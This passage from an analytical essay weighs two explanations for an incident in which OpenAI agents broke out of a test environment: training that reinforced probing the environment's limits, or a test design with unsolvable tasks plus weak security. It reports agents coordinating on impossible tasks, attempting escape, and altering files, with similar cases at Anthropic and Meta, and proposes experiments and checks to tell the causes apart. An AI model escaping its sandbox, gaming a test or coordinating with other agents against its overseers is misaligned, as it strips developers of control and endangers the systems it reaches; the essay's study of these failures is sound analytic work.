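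Tucker and colleagues would rely more on legal liability, which gives grounds for action without first settling a disputed argument about catastrophe. The panel had considered liability but noted that it is hard to prove what caused the harm, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one company. The panel had also stated that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that followed from companies' choices. Tucker and colleagues think the brief did not keep to this, for example when it described agents as willingly making a sacrifice for their group.

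They also criticise the panel as opaque. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties are a reason to check the panel's reasoning carefully, which others can do for this brief because much of its evidence is public.

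### What would settle the disagreement

On both accounts, OpenAI's security was inadequate. OpenAI also chose the training methods that worry the panel, so it bears responsibility either way. The accounts differ on whether better security and stronger legal incentives would be enough or developers must also change how they train agents.

OpenAI's findings support both sides. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) in the test that led to the breach, yet 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these. That supports Tucker and colleagues' argument that the test left agents without a legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach, and that training had reinforced this behaviour,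 as the panel's concern about training would suggest.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. In an environment sealed off from real systems, researchers could give the same model the same impossible tasks, but let half the agents report that a task can't be solved and stop without penalty. Suppose agents without this option try to escape in 40 of every 1,000 runs. If the rate falls to 2 among agents that have it, the design of the test was the main problem. If it falls only to 35, the model would need different training. The researchers would count escape attempts, so they would not have to decide whether an agent's written reasoning reveals a motive.

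Comparing companies would also help if they reported attempts separately from successes. Suppose two developers' agents try to get out equally often in similar tests, but one developer's agents succeed in a quarter of their attempts and the other's never do. The difference then lies in security. If the developers use similar security but one sees twenty times as many attempts, the difference is more likely to lie in training. Counts of successes alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could reflect similar training methods or similar carelessness.

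The strongest evidence of corporate failure would be in OpenAI's internal records. They could show who knew about the signs in May, why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and whether anyone objected to the July restart because of the risk. Liability would be a good remedy if managers overruled a clear warning to save time, but the threat of a lawsuit would have changed less if competent staff followed sensible procedures and still missed the danger. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, so some of these records may eventually come out in court. The AI Office may obtain others if the AI Act covers these incidents.

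A monitoring body can issue an advisory without waiting for any of this. On either account, other developers should check whether their agents have left a test environment, and companies that host models should check for altered files. If those checks cost €2 million across the industry and could avert €200 million of damage, they are worthwhile as long as the chance of averting it is above 1 percent. Three companies had reported such cases by late August.
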